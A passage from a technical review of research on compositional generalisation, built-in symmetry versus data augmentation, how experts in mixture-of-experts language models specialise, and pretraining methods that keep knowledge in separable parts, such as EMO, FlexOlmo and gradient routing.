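A dataset of photographs can grow enormously without adding many new combinations of concepts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images and the number of combinations independently. They chose two concepts with n values each, such as shape and colour, and trained a network on k combinations for each value. With three shapes and three colours, k = 2 means that six of the nine combinations appear in training.

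Even with four times as many images, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones when each value appeared in only one combination (n = 3, k = 1). This is an extreme test, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can establish whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. The results for k = 2 are more informative, since each value appears in two combinations, but the accuracy of digit recognition still fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in unseen colours.

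Adding combinations helped much more.

| Share of combinations in training | Internal representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Unreliable even for single concepts | Close to chance |
| 25% to 75% | Single concepts decodable, additive structure starting to form | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Close to a sum of one part per concept | Above 90% on most datasets |

The paper also proves that two combinations per value are enough if the representation is already an exact sum of independent parts. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations, while a network that had to learn the representation needed more than 75 for the best results. The difference shows roughly how much more data is needed without that structure. Pretraining partly makes up for its absence. CLIP and DINO did better than a network trained from scratch, but they too improved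 as the number of combinations rose.

Both 2025 studies found that varied combinations matter more than extra examples of familiar ones, and that success was associated with a representation from which a linear decoder can recover the parts. They differ on how much coverage is necessary. Redhardt and colleagues found that the required share of tasks fell as the number of possible tasks grew, whereas Uselis and colleagues saw the best results only when most combinations were in training. Uselis and colleagues also reported that more values per concept helped, but in that experiment they left out one combination per value, so the share of combinations in training also rose, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten.

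In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. Its success on new commands was 29% when its vocabulary allowed 48 commands and 85.1% when it allowed 180, so a larger vocabulary helped even though the share used in training stayed the same.

Larger networks do not reliably make up for missing data. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, reports no significant gain on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Each model was trained on 100,000 examples, so the result is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger models help when there is enough data.

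### How to read crossing learning curves

Equivariant networks allow a cleaner comparison between built-in and learned structure because researchers know exactly which symmetry the task has. They can build the symmetry into the network or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of its examples, which is called data augmentation. *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) compares these approaches on the task of predicting the direction from each of three points to their centre of mass. After training only on points in a plane, an equivariant network could also handle points elsewhere in space, but an ordinary network could not. The ordinary network eventually learned the task with augmentation, but augmentation usually requires more data and longer training.

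A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. In this invented example, learner A has a built-in structure that is almost right for the task, and learner B is general. A's error can never fall below 6%, because its structure is slightly wrong. Each tenfold increase in data halves the rest of A's error and all of B's.

| Training examples (invented) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
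| 1,000 | 14% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 5% |

A researcher would find that structure halves the error if they stopped at 10,000 examples, but that it does harm if they tested only at a million. The error curves cross because A's structure is false, the case Wang and colleagues analysed. An exactly true symmetry imposes no such minimum error, so a learner with one may keep a lower error than the general learner however much data is added.

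Suppose that A needs ten times as much computation per example as B. With the computation A uses to train on 10,000 examples, B can train on 100,000, and both then have an error of 10%. Matching computation instead of data therefore moves the crossing point to a much smaller dataset. But if only 10,000 examples exist, B cannot train on more, and the comparison at equal data is the relevant one. A fair test therefore has to report both comparisons.

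*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) reports that equivariant networks generalised better than ordinary networks trained on augmented data with about as many parameters. But an equivariant network can do far more computation with each parameter, so matching the number of parameters is a poor substitute for matching computation.

### Does the advantage of symmetry last?

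Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one on predicting how rigid objects move and collide. With a fixed computing budget, the equivariant model's advantage was greatest on small datasets. Data augmentation largely removed that advantage if the standard transformer could go through the data thousands of times.

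They then gave both models practically unlimited data and varied the computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary one's throughout. The fitted curves for a budget of C operations were

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The ordinary model's curve is slightly steeper, so the two curves would cross at about 10²⁷ operations. That is 100 million times the largest budget tested, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might never cross.

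The size of the advantage also depends on how one measures computation. According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. Their equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel much of its advantage in practice. The ordinary transformer also had some built-in structure. Like the equivariant model, it treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and forced each object to stay rigid, and the rigidity constraint substantially improved the results.

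Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion with molecules. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and found that error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), with a different exponent γ for each kind. The last column, calculated from their fitted exponents, gives the increase in data needed to halve the error when data are the limiting factor.

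| Network | How it represents geometry | γ | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.14 | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 4 times |
| eSEN | More detailed rotating quantities | 0.40 | 2.5 times |

Ten times as much computation reduces the unconstrained network's error by 28% and eSEN's by 60%, so the gap between them widens with scale. The networks ranked the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Augmentation did not raise the unconstrained network's exponent. Their fitted curves for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Contrary to the usual expectation, GemNet-OC does better below that point and eSEN, which has the richer built-in representation, does better above it.

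Symmetry may not explain all of this. A molecule with 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three of them, so theories based on dimension alone would predict a small change in the exponent. The four networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they combine in each calculation. eSEN is equivariant throughout, but its exponent was higher with more detailed geometric quantities, so part of the benefit seems to come from the detail of the representation.

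Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out the strongest general learner, the ordinary transformer, because training became unstable as the models grew. Kreiman and colleagues, however, trained one with a billion parameters that was competitive with eSEN. The results are compatible if transformers improve faster than the unconstrained network in the table, but neither study tests this. Kreiman and colleagues compared their transformer with eSEN at a matched budget and did not measure whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

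### AlphaFold 3 and the move to augmentation

Many designers have dropped equivariant architectures, most prominently in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built into its architecture, but AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this with an unconstrained network and data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems for generating molecules and materials that made the same choice. Their designers found that augmentation gave similar performance with simpler code and less computation.

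The choice between built-in structure and scale depends on convenience as well as accuracy. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, points out that large companies can often afford the computation but lack staff time to develop and debug models. It also notes evidence that built-in equivariance can improve faster as data grow, while augmentation can be more accurate when data are scarce. If that pattern holds widely, designers who abandon equivariance because their datasets have become large may be giving it up just as it becomes more useful.

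AlphaFold 3's designers knew that a molecule's orientation should not affect its structure, and they supplied that knowledge through the training examples instead of the architecture. Because the network did not have to learn this symmetry unaided, and because AlphaFold 3 differed from AlphaFold 2 in many other respects, its success does not settle whether more data and larger models can replace built-in structure.

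Adding missing cases to the training data is easy for rotations, because a program can rotate any molecule at random. It is harder when nobody knows how to generate the missing cases. For example, if a network must recognise unfamiliar combinations of objects and attributes in photographs, a designer can't produce those combinations just by rotating the pictures already in the dataset.

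## What the experts inside trained language models specialise in

Many of the largest language models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain built-in modules called experts. Despite the name, nobody assigns each expert a subject such as chemistry or law. Any division of labour emerges during training, and researchers have to infer it from which experts the router chooses and what those experts contribute.

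Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, has eight experts in each layer, and its router picks two of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. Later models have far more experts, often 64 or 128 per layer, which leaves more room for subject specialists, and some of their developers reported finding them. Four studies from 2026 re-examined the question and came to different conclusions.

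### The same few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, does most of the processing whatever the subject. They studied three open models: OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. The router picks eight experts per token in OLMoE and Qwen3, and six in DeepSeek. DeepSeek also has two shared experts that process every token, which its designers added so that the others could specialise.

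The researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they sorted into nine areas such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the highest-ranking experts, keeping six or eight to match the number that the router picks. They then compared the lists for each pair of areas:

J = (experts on both lists) / (experts on either list)

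Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, and identical lists score 1. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 64 experts would share one expert on average and score about 0.07. The models averaged 0.87, so the lists for different subjects were nearly the same.

To count as part of a layer's committee, an expert had to be on the list for more than 80% of the areas and have a rank that was high on average and stable. Committees had one to five members. In one DeepSeek layer, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the router's weight. In several areas, the router tended to send words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members, while it scattered technical terms among many experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar and the other experts supply specialised knowledge.

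They recorded routing at only the last of the dozens of tokens in each question, which may have inflated the overlap. Exam prompts usually end the same way, for example with "Answer:", so the router may have received a similar input every time. The model's representation at that token also contains information about the rest of the question, but the subject might have affected routing more at a word like "enzyme" or "plaintiff".

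Other figures in the paper support this suspicion. In OLMoE, only about 12% to 20% of a layer's experts (roughly 8 to 13 of 64) received noticeable weight. If the same experts received the weight on every token, most experts would have gone almost unused during training, which load balancing is meant to prevent.

To check whether the exam format caused this concentration of weight, the researchers repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the weight, so the format alone does not explain the concentration. But they grouped these texts by language, so the check did not compare subjects. Like the original analysis, it also appears to have relied on the last token.

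For this check on web text, the paper lists 28 committee members across 14 layers. Only eight of them were also on the exam committee for the same layer, and in six layers the two committees had no members in common. Membership also changed when the researchers let OLMoE's router pick six experts instead of eight, with only 39% of the original members remaining. The committee may be much the same for every exam subject, but the model does not use one fixed core of experts for all text.

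### The same talks in Hebrew and English

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) compared routing in Hebrew and English. It avoided the problem with the last token by counting every token of content in 1,300 passages, drawn mainly from talks, that exist in both languages. Because the two versions have the same subject matter, differences in routing must come from the language. The study tested Nemotron-3-Nano and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, both of which have 128 routed experts per layer.

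They measured how evenly a layer used its experts by the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where pᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i. If a layer uses all 128 experts equally, H is 7 bits, and if it uses only 16 of them equally, H is 4 bits. In the final layers of both models, the entropy for Hebrew dropped sharply as tokens crowded into a small set of experts. English showed little of this pattern. In the final layers of Qwen3, Wang and colleagues had found committees that received up to half of the weight on English exam questions. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the end of an exam question is not typical of English text.

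The crowding seems to result from a shortage of training data, since both models were trained on far less Hebrew than English. When Bar Joseph and colleagues continued training on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, Hebrew tokens spread over more experts, and the two languages came to share more of them. Japanese showed a similar pattern before and after extra training. In the deepest layers of the Japanese models, most of the imbalance remained after fine-tuning on examples of good responses, a later and narrower stage of training.

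The strength of the load-balancing penalty affected how far the routing could change. Without the penalty, the experts' assignments stayed close to the original ones. A commonly used strength made training unstable, and a tenth of that strength worked best.

In these models, language-specific experts were a symptom of poor training. Test scores in Hebrew and Japanese improved as the specialisation declined, although extra text in those languages would probably have raised the scores even with the same routing. The experts were most clearly divided by language when the models handled Hebrew worst, so a designer who aimed for that division could have favoured a worse model.

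### Jobs as narrow as closing a bracket

Subjects and languages may be the wrong categories for describing what experts specialise in. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) started from the experts' behaviour and looked for a description that fit it. They examined every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5.

For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it made its largest contributions. They measured a contribution as the expert's weight from the router multiplied by the size of its output, because the router can choose an expert that adds almost nothing. A language model read the passages and described the expert's job in one sentence. The table gives an example of each kind of job they found.

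| Kind of job | Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1 | Completes chemical terms with endings such as "-amine" |
| Syntax | ERNIE, layer 15 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Subject matter | OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues patent and legal documents |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |

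Some experts were even narrower. One responded to the administrative geography of Iran, and another to the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks, which may occur only within one subject but do not cover all of it.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. In the first, another language model used each description to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "active" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of active passages the model finds). Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

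For the second test, they wrote new sentences from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should become active at the final "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose it in 80% of cases. But OLMoE's router picks only eight of 64 experts, so it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. The evidence for the descriptions therefore comes from the matching sentences.

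### Spices and C code in one expert

A description can fit an expert's largest contributions but miss most of what the expert does. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that experts do specialise, but in collections of unrelated things, unlike a medical expert, which would handle related topics such as anatomy, diseases and surgery.

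The researchers studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They broke down the models' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to reconstruct it as a combination of a few features from a very large set (32,768 for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss). Many features correspond to something a person can name. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that contributed most to predicting whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

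A perfect subject specialist would have all 20 features in one group. If features landed in 50 equal groups at random, the expected number of groups with at least one feature would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

In the deepest layer tested in each model, experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to spices and herbs and to a type of instruction in C programs. Another responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

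These averages are well below the random figure, so experts have some thematic coherence, but they are closer to that figure than to a single group. The prediction of one group is rather strict, because with 50 groups a broad subject such as medicine could easily occupy several, and an expert that handled only medicine would still score above 1. The result is strong evidence against experts with one narrow theme and somewhat weaker evidence against experts with a broad one. The examples of spices and C code are harder to fit into any subject.

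Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions that list an expert's separate jobs, and tested them under harder conditions than Herbst and colleagues had used. Only 15% of the passages were positive, which is close to how often a router picks any one expert, and the passages were not limited to the expert's largest contributions. Under these conditions, descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.38 in gpt-oss and 0.31 in OLMoE, where 19% of them scored zero. The new descriptions averaged 0.49 in gpt-oss and 0.60 in OLMoE.

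The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are. Still, the drop suggests that an expert can have one obvious function and many less obvious ones. The longer descriptions were also far from complete, and in gpt-oss about half of the "active" predictions based on them were wrong.

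### Why unrelated jobs might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training would produce mixed experts. One is interference. An expert has a limited number of internal units, or neurons, and if it handles two topics that often occur together, their signals can interfere. Spices and C code rarely appear in the same context, so an expert could use overlapping neurons for both and seldom have to process them at once. Interference is therefore a reason to put dissimilar topics in the same module and keep similar ones apart, whereas in the arithmetic task it was a reason to keep different operations in separate modules.

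This argument draws on superposition, the theory that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons. The theory has critics, as the work on individual neurons discussed below shows.

The other reason is load balancing. The penalty described earlier usually applies to each batch of training examples. Suppose a batch contains only chemistry texts and a layer has 64 experts. If the router sends the tokens evenly to four chemistry experts, the penalty is 16, compared with 1 for an even load across all 64. The router can lower the penalty by spreading chemistry over many experts. Over thousands of batches, each expert would then receive a little of every subject.

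This effect should be strongest in small batches, because a large batch contains many subjects and specialists in each could all be used at once. OLMoE's batches contained about four million tokens, enough to cover a wide range of texts, yet its experts were about as mixed as those of gpt-oss, whose batch size OpenAI has not reported. Load balancing therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause in OLMoE, unless its training calculated the penalty on much smaller portions of a batch. Lasy and colleagues did not train models with different penalties or batch sizes, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

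Wang and colleagues suggest instead that load balancing wastes capacity because it works against a natural tendency to rely on a central group of experts. They did not train a model to test this either.

### Neurons that belong to a subject

The argument about interference depends on what happens inside an expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for specialisation among neurons, using six models and nine groups of texts. Eight of the groups covered four kinds of content (chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text), each as multiple-choice questions and as free writing. The ninth was computer code.

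A neuron in an expert adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is and by the weight that the router gives the expert. The size of its contribution to one token is

contribution = router's weight × activity × size of the pattern

ignoring signs. With a weight of 0.5, an activity of 4 and a pattern of size 3, this is 6. The researchers combined the contributions over all tokens by adding their squares and taking the square root. They then selected the top 6.25% of the neurons in each layer for each group of texts.

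For two samples of texts from the same group, 58% to 74% of the selected neurons were the same, depending on the model. For samples from different groups, the overlap was 15% to 24%, still more than the roughly 6% expected from random selection. The models thus used largely different neurons for different subjects.

The choice of neurons also depended on format. For the same kind of content, the neurons selected from multiple-choice questions and from free writing overlapped by 35%, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format, averaged over several selection sizes. A shared exam format could therefore make different subjects look more alike than they would in ordinary text, which is another reason for caution about the standing committee.

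Zhou and colleagues then looked at which experts contained the specialised neurons, counting only neurons selected for a single group of texts. If medicine accounts for 10% of these neurons overall but 30% of those in one expert, medicine is enriched threefold in that expert. On average, only 13% to 23% of experts were clearly enriched for a given group, but they held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected only for that group. On new texts, these experts also received a larger share of the tokens from their own group than from other groups, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

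Experts therefore have subject preferences, though most serve several subjects. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a neuron's measured importance includes the router's weight and rises when the router often chooses its expert. After the researchers corrected for how often each expert was used, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it remained positive in every model.

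Routing can also look settled while the work inside experts is still changing. Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's experts and neurons by importance at successive points in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Between consecutive saved points, the median correlation was 0.99 for the experts' ranking and 0.94 for the neurons' ranking. The small changes added up, and the correlation for neurons between the first and last saved points was only 0.34.

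### Whether single neurons have single jobs

Neurons may be cleaner units than experts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that many researchers were wrong for years to consider neurons too mixed to study individually. A neuron can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model without experts, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Results were broadly similar for models with and without experts.

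The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and also suggests why a neuron might only appear to mix unrelated things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two arbitrary patterns. Cammarata argues that this kind of growth explains most of the apparent mixing that researchers had attributed to superposition. If so, the interference argument of Lasy and colleagues has less support. Some of the seemingly unrelated jobs in their experts might also share an origin that nobody has traced.

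In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At each step, they switched off the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some had mixed roles.

Even if each neuron had one clear job, a large model would still be hard to follow, because so many neurons take part in every prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

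Another way to judge a neuron is by its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" to both answers, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. They also found that individual facts depend on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

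Herbst and colleagues had reported a larger difference between models with and without experts. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, and trained a classifier to detect each concept from as few as one neuron. A single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept in a mixture-of-experts model, but much less often in an ordinary one. They asked whether each concept has its own neuron, whereas Cammarata asked whether each neuron does only one thing. Both results can be right, because a concept can be spread over ten neurons that each do one thing. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

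### How one layer can support all of these descriptions

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they describe different units. In a hypothetical layer, expert A handles the ends of questions, while expert B handles both spice names and C code, with separate neurons for each topic. Researchers who record routing at the end of exam questions will find A active in every subject. If they list all the text routed to B, they will find two unrelated topics. If they look only at B's largest contributions, they may find only code, and if they examine its neurons, they will find one group for cooking and another for programming.

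| Unit | Inputs examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts (Wang and colleagues) | Last token of exam questions | Nearly the same group in every subject |
| Expert (Herbst and colleagues) | Its largest contributions | A narrow task |
| Expert (Lasy and colleagues) | Features that predict its selection | Several unrelated topics |
| Neuron (Zhou and colleagues) | All tokens in nine groups of texts | Sets that differ by subject and format |

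Zhou and colleagues found that experts favour the subjects whose neurons they hold, which conflicts with the claim in Wang and colleagues' title that specialisation is an illusion. One sentence also seems too short to describe what an expert does, though it can identify when the expert has its strongest effect.

The evidence is fairly consistent that the experts in these models favour certain school subjects but do not each cover one. The division that best predicts what happens inside the model is finer than the division into experts and often cuts across it. These models have structural modularity by design, but much of their functional specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts.

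### What happens when researchers remove a part

Routing records show which experts processed a token, but not whether other experts could have done the job equally well. Wang and colleagues tried to settle this for the standing committee by preventing DeepSeek-V2-Lite from using it in one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced the share of exam questions the model answered correctly from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions.

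The committee clearly matters, but almost any model would suffer if it lost the experts it relies on most. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the result with the effect of removing other experts, such as ones used equally often. A score of 3% on a multiple-choice exam is also far below what guessing would earn, which suggests that the model broke down in general. A general breakdown would be little evidence that the committee handles reasoning in particular.

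A comparison by Zhou and colleagues is more informative because it removed the same number of neurons in both cases, half of those in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used texts from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the model solved 0.6% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test. When they used only the five domains that involve free writing, including code, it solved 63.4%. The model's ability to program therefore depended on which neurons remained.

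Even this kind of test can mislead about where knowledge is stored. A model may fail after losing some neurons because it can no longer retrieve or express a fact that other neurons still store. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models trained to forget hazardous information and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

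Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert can take part in a task without specialising in it. An expert often used for Spanish, for example, may be used mostly for other things. Other researchers have removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, or changed whether a model refuses requests by switching off a few experts. These results show only that some experts take part in those tasks.

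### Tidy routing and new cases

None of these studies tested whether models with more specialised experts do better on new combinations of familiar parts. Routing statistics cannot show whether they do, because models with the same statistics can generalise well or poorly. Suppose one expert adds quantities in recipes and another adds prices in invoices. The routing would look like a division by subject, but the model would have learned addition twice, as the small networks of Csordás and colleagues did.

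Conversely, an expert that responds to spices and C code might look like an arbitrary mixture but perform one operation that both require, just as the "John" neuron serves two unrelated questions. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing. If they group tokens by processing, a mixed expert would have a wider scope than one that responds to a single kind of text, since anything it learned from one kind could apply to the other.

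The choice of texts limits the neuron studies too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire papers, points out that one purpose of studying a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues used a neuron's description to predict with 95% accuracy whether it would be active in a passage, but they compared passages that activated the neuron with random text. That is an in-distribution test, and a neuron's role could change on inputs unlike any in the sample.

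A more direct experiment would teach a model a new way of adding using only recipes, then test it on invoices. If the improvement carried over only when both kinds of text used the same experts or neurons, that would be evidence that how a model divides work among its parts affects how widely it can apply what it learns.

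## Language models pretrained to keep knowledge in separate parts

Researchers can test more directly where a language model stores knowledge by training it so that what it learns about each subject should end up in a known part. They can then remove that part, or everything else, and measure what the model can still do.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts separately for each token, so a single medical article can use most of the experts in a layer. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added a training rule that the router must choose experts for all the tokens in a document from the same pool. Most documents stay on one subject, so document boundaries can replace subject labels.

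The router begins as usual by giving each expert a weight for each token. EMO then averages these weights over the whole document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into the pool. It sets the weights of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest. For an expert in the pool with an original weight of p, the new weight is

p / (sum of the token's weights for all experts in the pool)

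Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, whose average weights for a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If d is 2, the pool contains A and B. A token with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go mainly to C, but under the rule its weights become 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Those two experts therefore have to learn most of what the document requires, including its grammar. (EMO also has one shared expert per layer that processes every token.)

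In smaller trial runs, a model that always trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam when it could use 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% when it could use all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a random pool size for each document. The resulting model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

Load balancing also had to change, because a penalty calculated on only a few documents spreads each subject over many experts, as Lasy and colleagues noted. EMO measures expert use across a much larger set of documents, so medical articles can use one pool of experts and legal articles another, as long as all the experts are used overall.

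### Keeping an eighth of the experts

The finished model has 14 billion parameters, uses about 1 billion of them for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues compared it with a standard model that had the same architecture and training data.

| Test, with all experts | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
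| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

They describe EMO as matching the standard model, but it was slightly behind on four of the five measures.

The researchers then cut both models down for one subject at a time. They ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average weight, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss would leave the standard model barely above chance. EMO still scored 39.9% with 12.5% of its experts, keeping more than four-fifths of its lead over guessing.

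With only eight experts per layer, the standard model answered a question about hours of sleep by repeating the number 2005. EMO worked through the same question in sentences and got it right. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's matched word classes such as prepositions.

EMO's small subsets did worse on the exam's "other" category, which contains miscellaneous questions. In the smaller trial runs, they scored below models of the same size trained from scratch. The averages for the cut-down models exclude this category, which is reasonable for a test of single subjects but makes the subsets look more generally useful than they are.

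Applying the rule only late in training also helps. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the rule while training it on 50 billion more. With 32 experts per layer, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO and roughly 32% for the standard model.

These experiments show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the rest of the model lacks knowledge of it. The shared experts and the attention layers learn from every document, so they could hold some of the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content, but they did not test this.

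### FlexOlmo: subjects assigned by hand

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, took the opposite approach and gave each dataset its own expert, so that organisations could contribute to a shared model without handing over their private data. They started with a public model trained on general web text, then trained a separate expert on each of seven datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts.

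Each new expert started as a copy of the public model's expert and trained alongside the original, with the original and the attention layers frozen. Experts trained without the frozen public expert diverged too much to work together. The public expert links them, much as shared training tasks linked the modules in Schug and colleagues' study.

Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41% higher than the public model, in relative terms. It also outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. On some tests, no single expert improved on the public model but several together did, so experts trained separately could still complement one another.

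Unlike EMO, FlexOlmo guarantees that everything the model learned from a particular dataset can be removed. The code dataset changed only the code expert and its entry in the router, so deleting them removes all that the dataset added. Some knowledge of code may remain, because public web pages can contain code too. Someone must also sort FlexOlmo's training data in advance, and Wang and colleagues argue that fixed categories make a model less adaptable to new subjects.

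### Controlling which parameters learn

A third approach lets most of the model process every text but controls which parameters learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. In ordinary training, each example changes every parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the error. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies this change by a mask α:

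change in parameter = −(learning rate) × α × gradient

Training on the example updates the parameter as usual if α is 1 and leaves it unchanged if α is 0, although the model still uses the parameter to process the example.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt them. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first half of this code and the digits 5 to 9 only the second. A new decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation would not have happened by itself, because an ordinary network trained on only one of the two sets could also encode the other quite accurately.

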